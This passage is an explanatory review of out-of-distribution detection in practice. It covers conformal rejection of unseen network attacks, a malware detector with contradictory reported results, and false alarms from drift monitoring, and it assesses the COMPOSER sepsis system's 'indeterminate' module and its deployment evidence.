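Guan and Tibshirani tested their conformal method on network connections from a 1999 competition. The known classes were normal traffic and two types of attack, and the OOD rows were other attacks. An ordinary random forest labelled more than half of these unseen attacks as normal. The conformal method flagged 97.3% of them (8,581 connections) by giving them no label. It also flagged about 0.06% of the connections from known classes, or roughly 140 false alarms, so about 98% of the alerts were for unseen attacks.

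Unseen attacks made up about 3.5% of the test data. If the share were one in a thousand, as in the dispute example, the same two rates would make about 63% of the alerts real, which is still far better than 1.6%.

However, the method used the unlabelled test data, which contained thousands of unseen attacks, to train a classifier that separates each known class from that data. In an artificial test with ten features, this approach flagged 84% of OOD rows, compared with 46% for a method that uses only each class's own density. A service that receives few OOD rows, or has to decide about each row immediately, would benefit less. The researchers also split the known traffic at random, so the result does not show how many false alarms later normal traffic would cause.

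*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, December 2025) applies spherical boundaries to malware. It represents programs as images and models each malware family as a spherical Gaussian in latent space. A program counts as familiar if its z-score for at least one family is between −1 and 1. In a normal distribution, 32% of values lie outside that range, so the rule could flag many programs from known families.

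On one benchmark, MAD-OOD had an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 61.1% for the softmax baseline and 84.6% for the best competitor. But contradictions in the paper make these results hard to trust. It lists 94.0% as the method's false-positive rate in one table and as its true-positive rate in another. The method supposedly needs no OOD data in training, yet the paper describes training and validation sets that include OOD samples. The experiments used stored benchmarks and provide no alert volumes from a working security system.

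DNN-GDITD's results on the synthetic payment table likewise cannot show how many alerts fraud investigators would receive or what they would find.

Gradual changes, such as sensor drift, may be visible in a batch of rows before any single row looks unusual. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with methods that compare each new batch with reference data. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure, raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 rows. Correcting for the number of tests reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect. The correction matters for wide tables because testing each of the payment table's 943 columns once a day at the 5% level would produce about 47 false alarms a day if nothing had changed.

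### A sepsis alarm that can withhold its prediction

COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records, has a conformal module that marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate". Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, first tested it on stored records of 515,720 patients from two health systems. They compared each new case with separate reference sets of septic and non-septic cases, so they could control the rejection rate for each group independently.

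The module rejected about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The rare class therefore had a smaller share of its windows rejected than the common one, the opposite of the dispute example. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of septic patients had every relevant window rejected. This is encouraging evidence for calibrating classes separately, at least when each has plenty of data.

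In the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network when both were set to detect 80% of cases. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the conformal module, because COMPOSER also differed from the network in other ways. The detection rate for OOD cases is unknown because nobody had labelled which cases were OOD.

If a model rejected a quarter of its hourly windows, as in the intensive-care data, a 20-bed intensive-care unit would have about 120 indeterminate results a day, too many for anyone to review. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting the cases by risk and missing data, so that some could prompt more laboratory tests. They also propose tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate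 results as a sign that the model needs updating.

COMPOSER later went into use in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it. Nurses received an average of 235 sepsis alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In about 55% of cases they reported that they would notify a physician immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The study does not report how many live cases the module marked as indeterminate or what happened to those patients.

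After COMPOSER was launched, mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without it. The rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated improvement comes from the predicted rise in mortality. The decrease was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients and had no comparison group from the same period. Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study cannot show whether its OOD module helped, because the complete system monitored every patient. A trial could isolate the module's effect by randomly assigning emergency departments to use COMPOSER with or without it, then comparing false alarms, missed sepsis and deaths.

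*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later sepsis system that still uses COMPOSER's module to reject unfamiliar cases and data-entry errors. The system makes no prediction for unfamiliar cases. When COMPOSER's risk score falls in a range of high uncertainty, a language model provides a second assessment by checking for 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.
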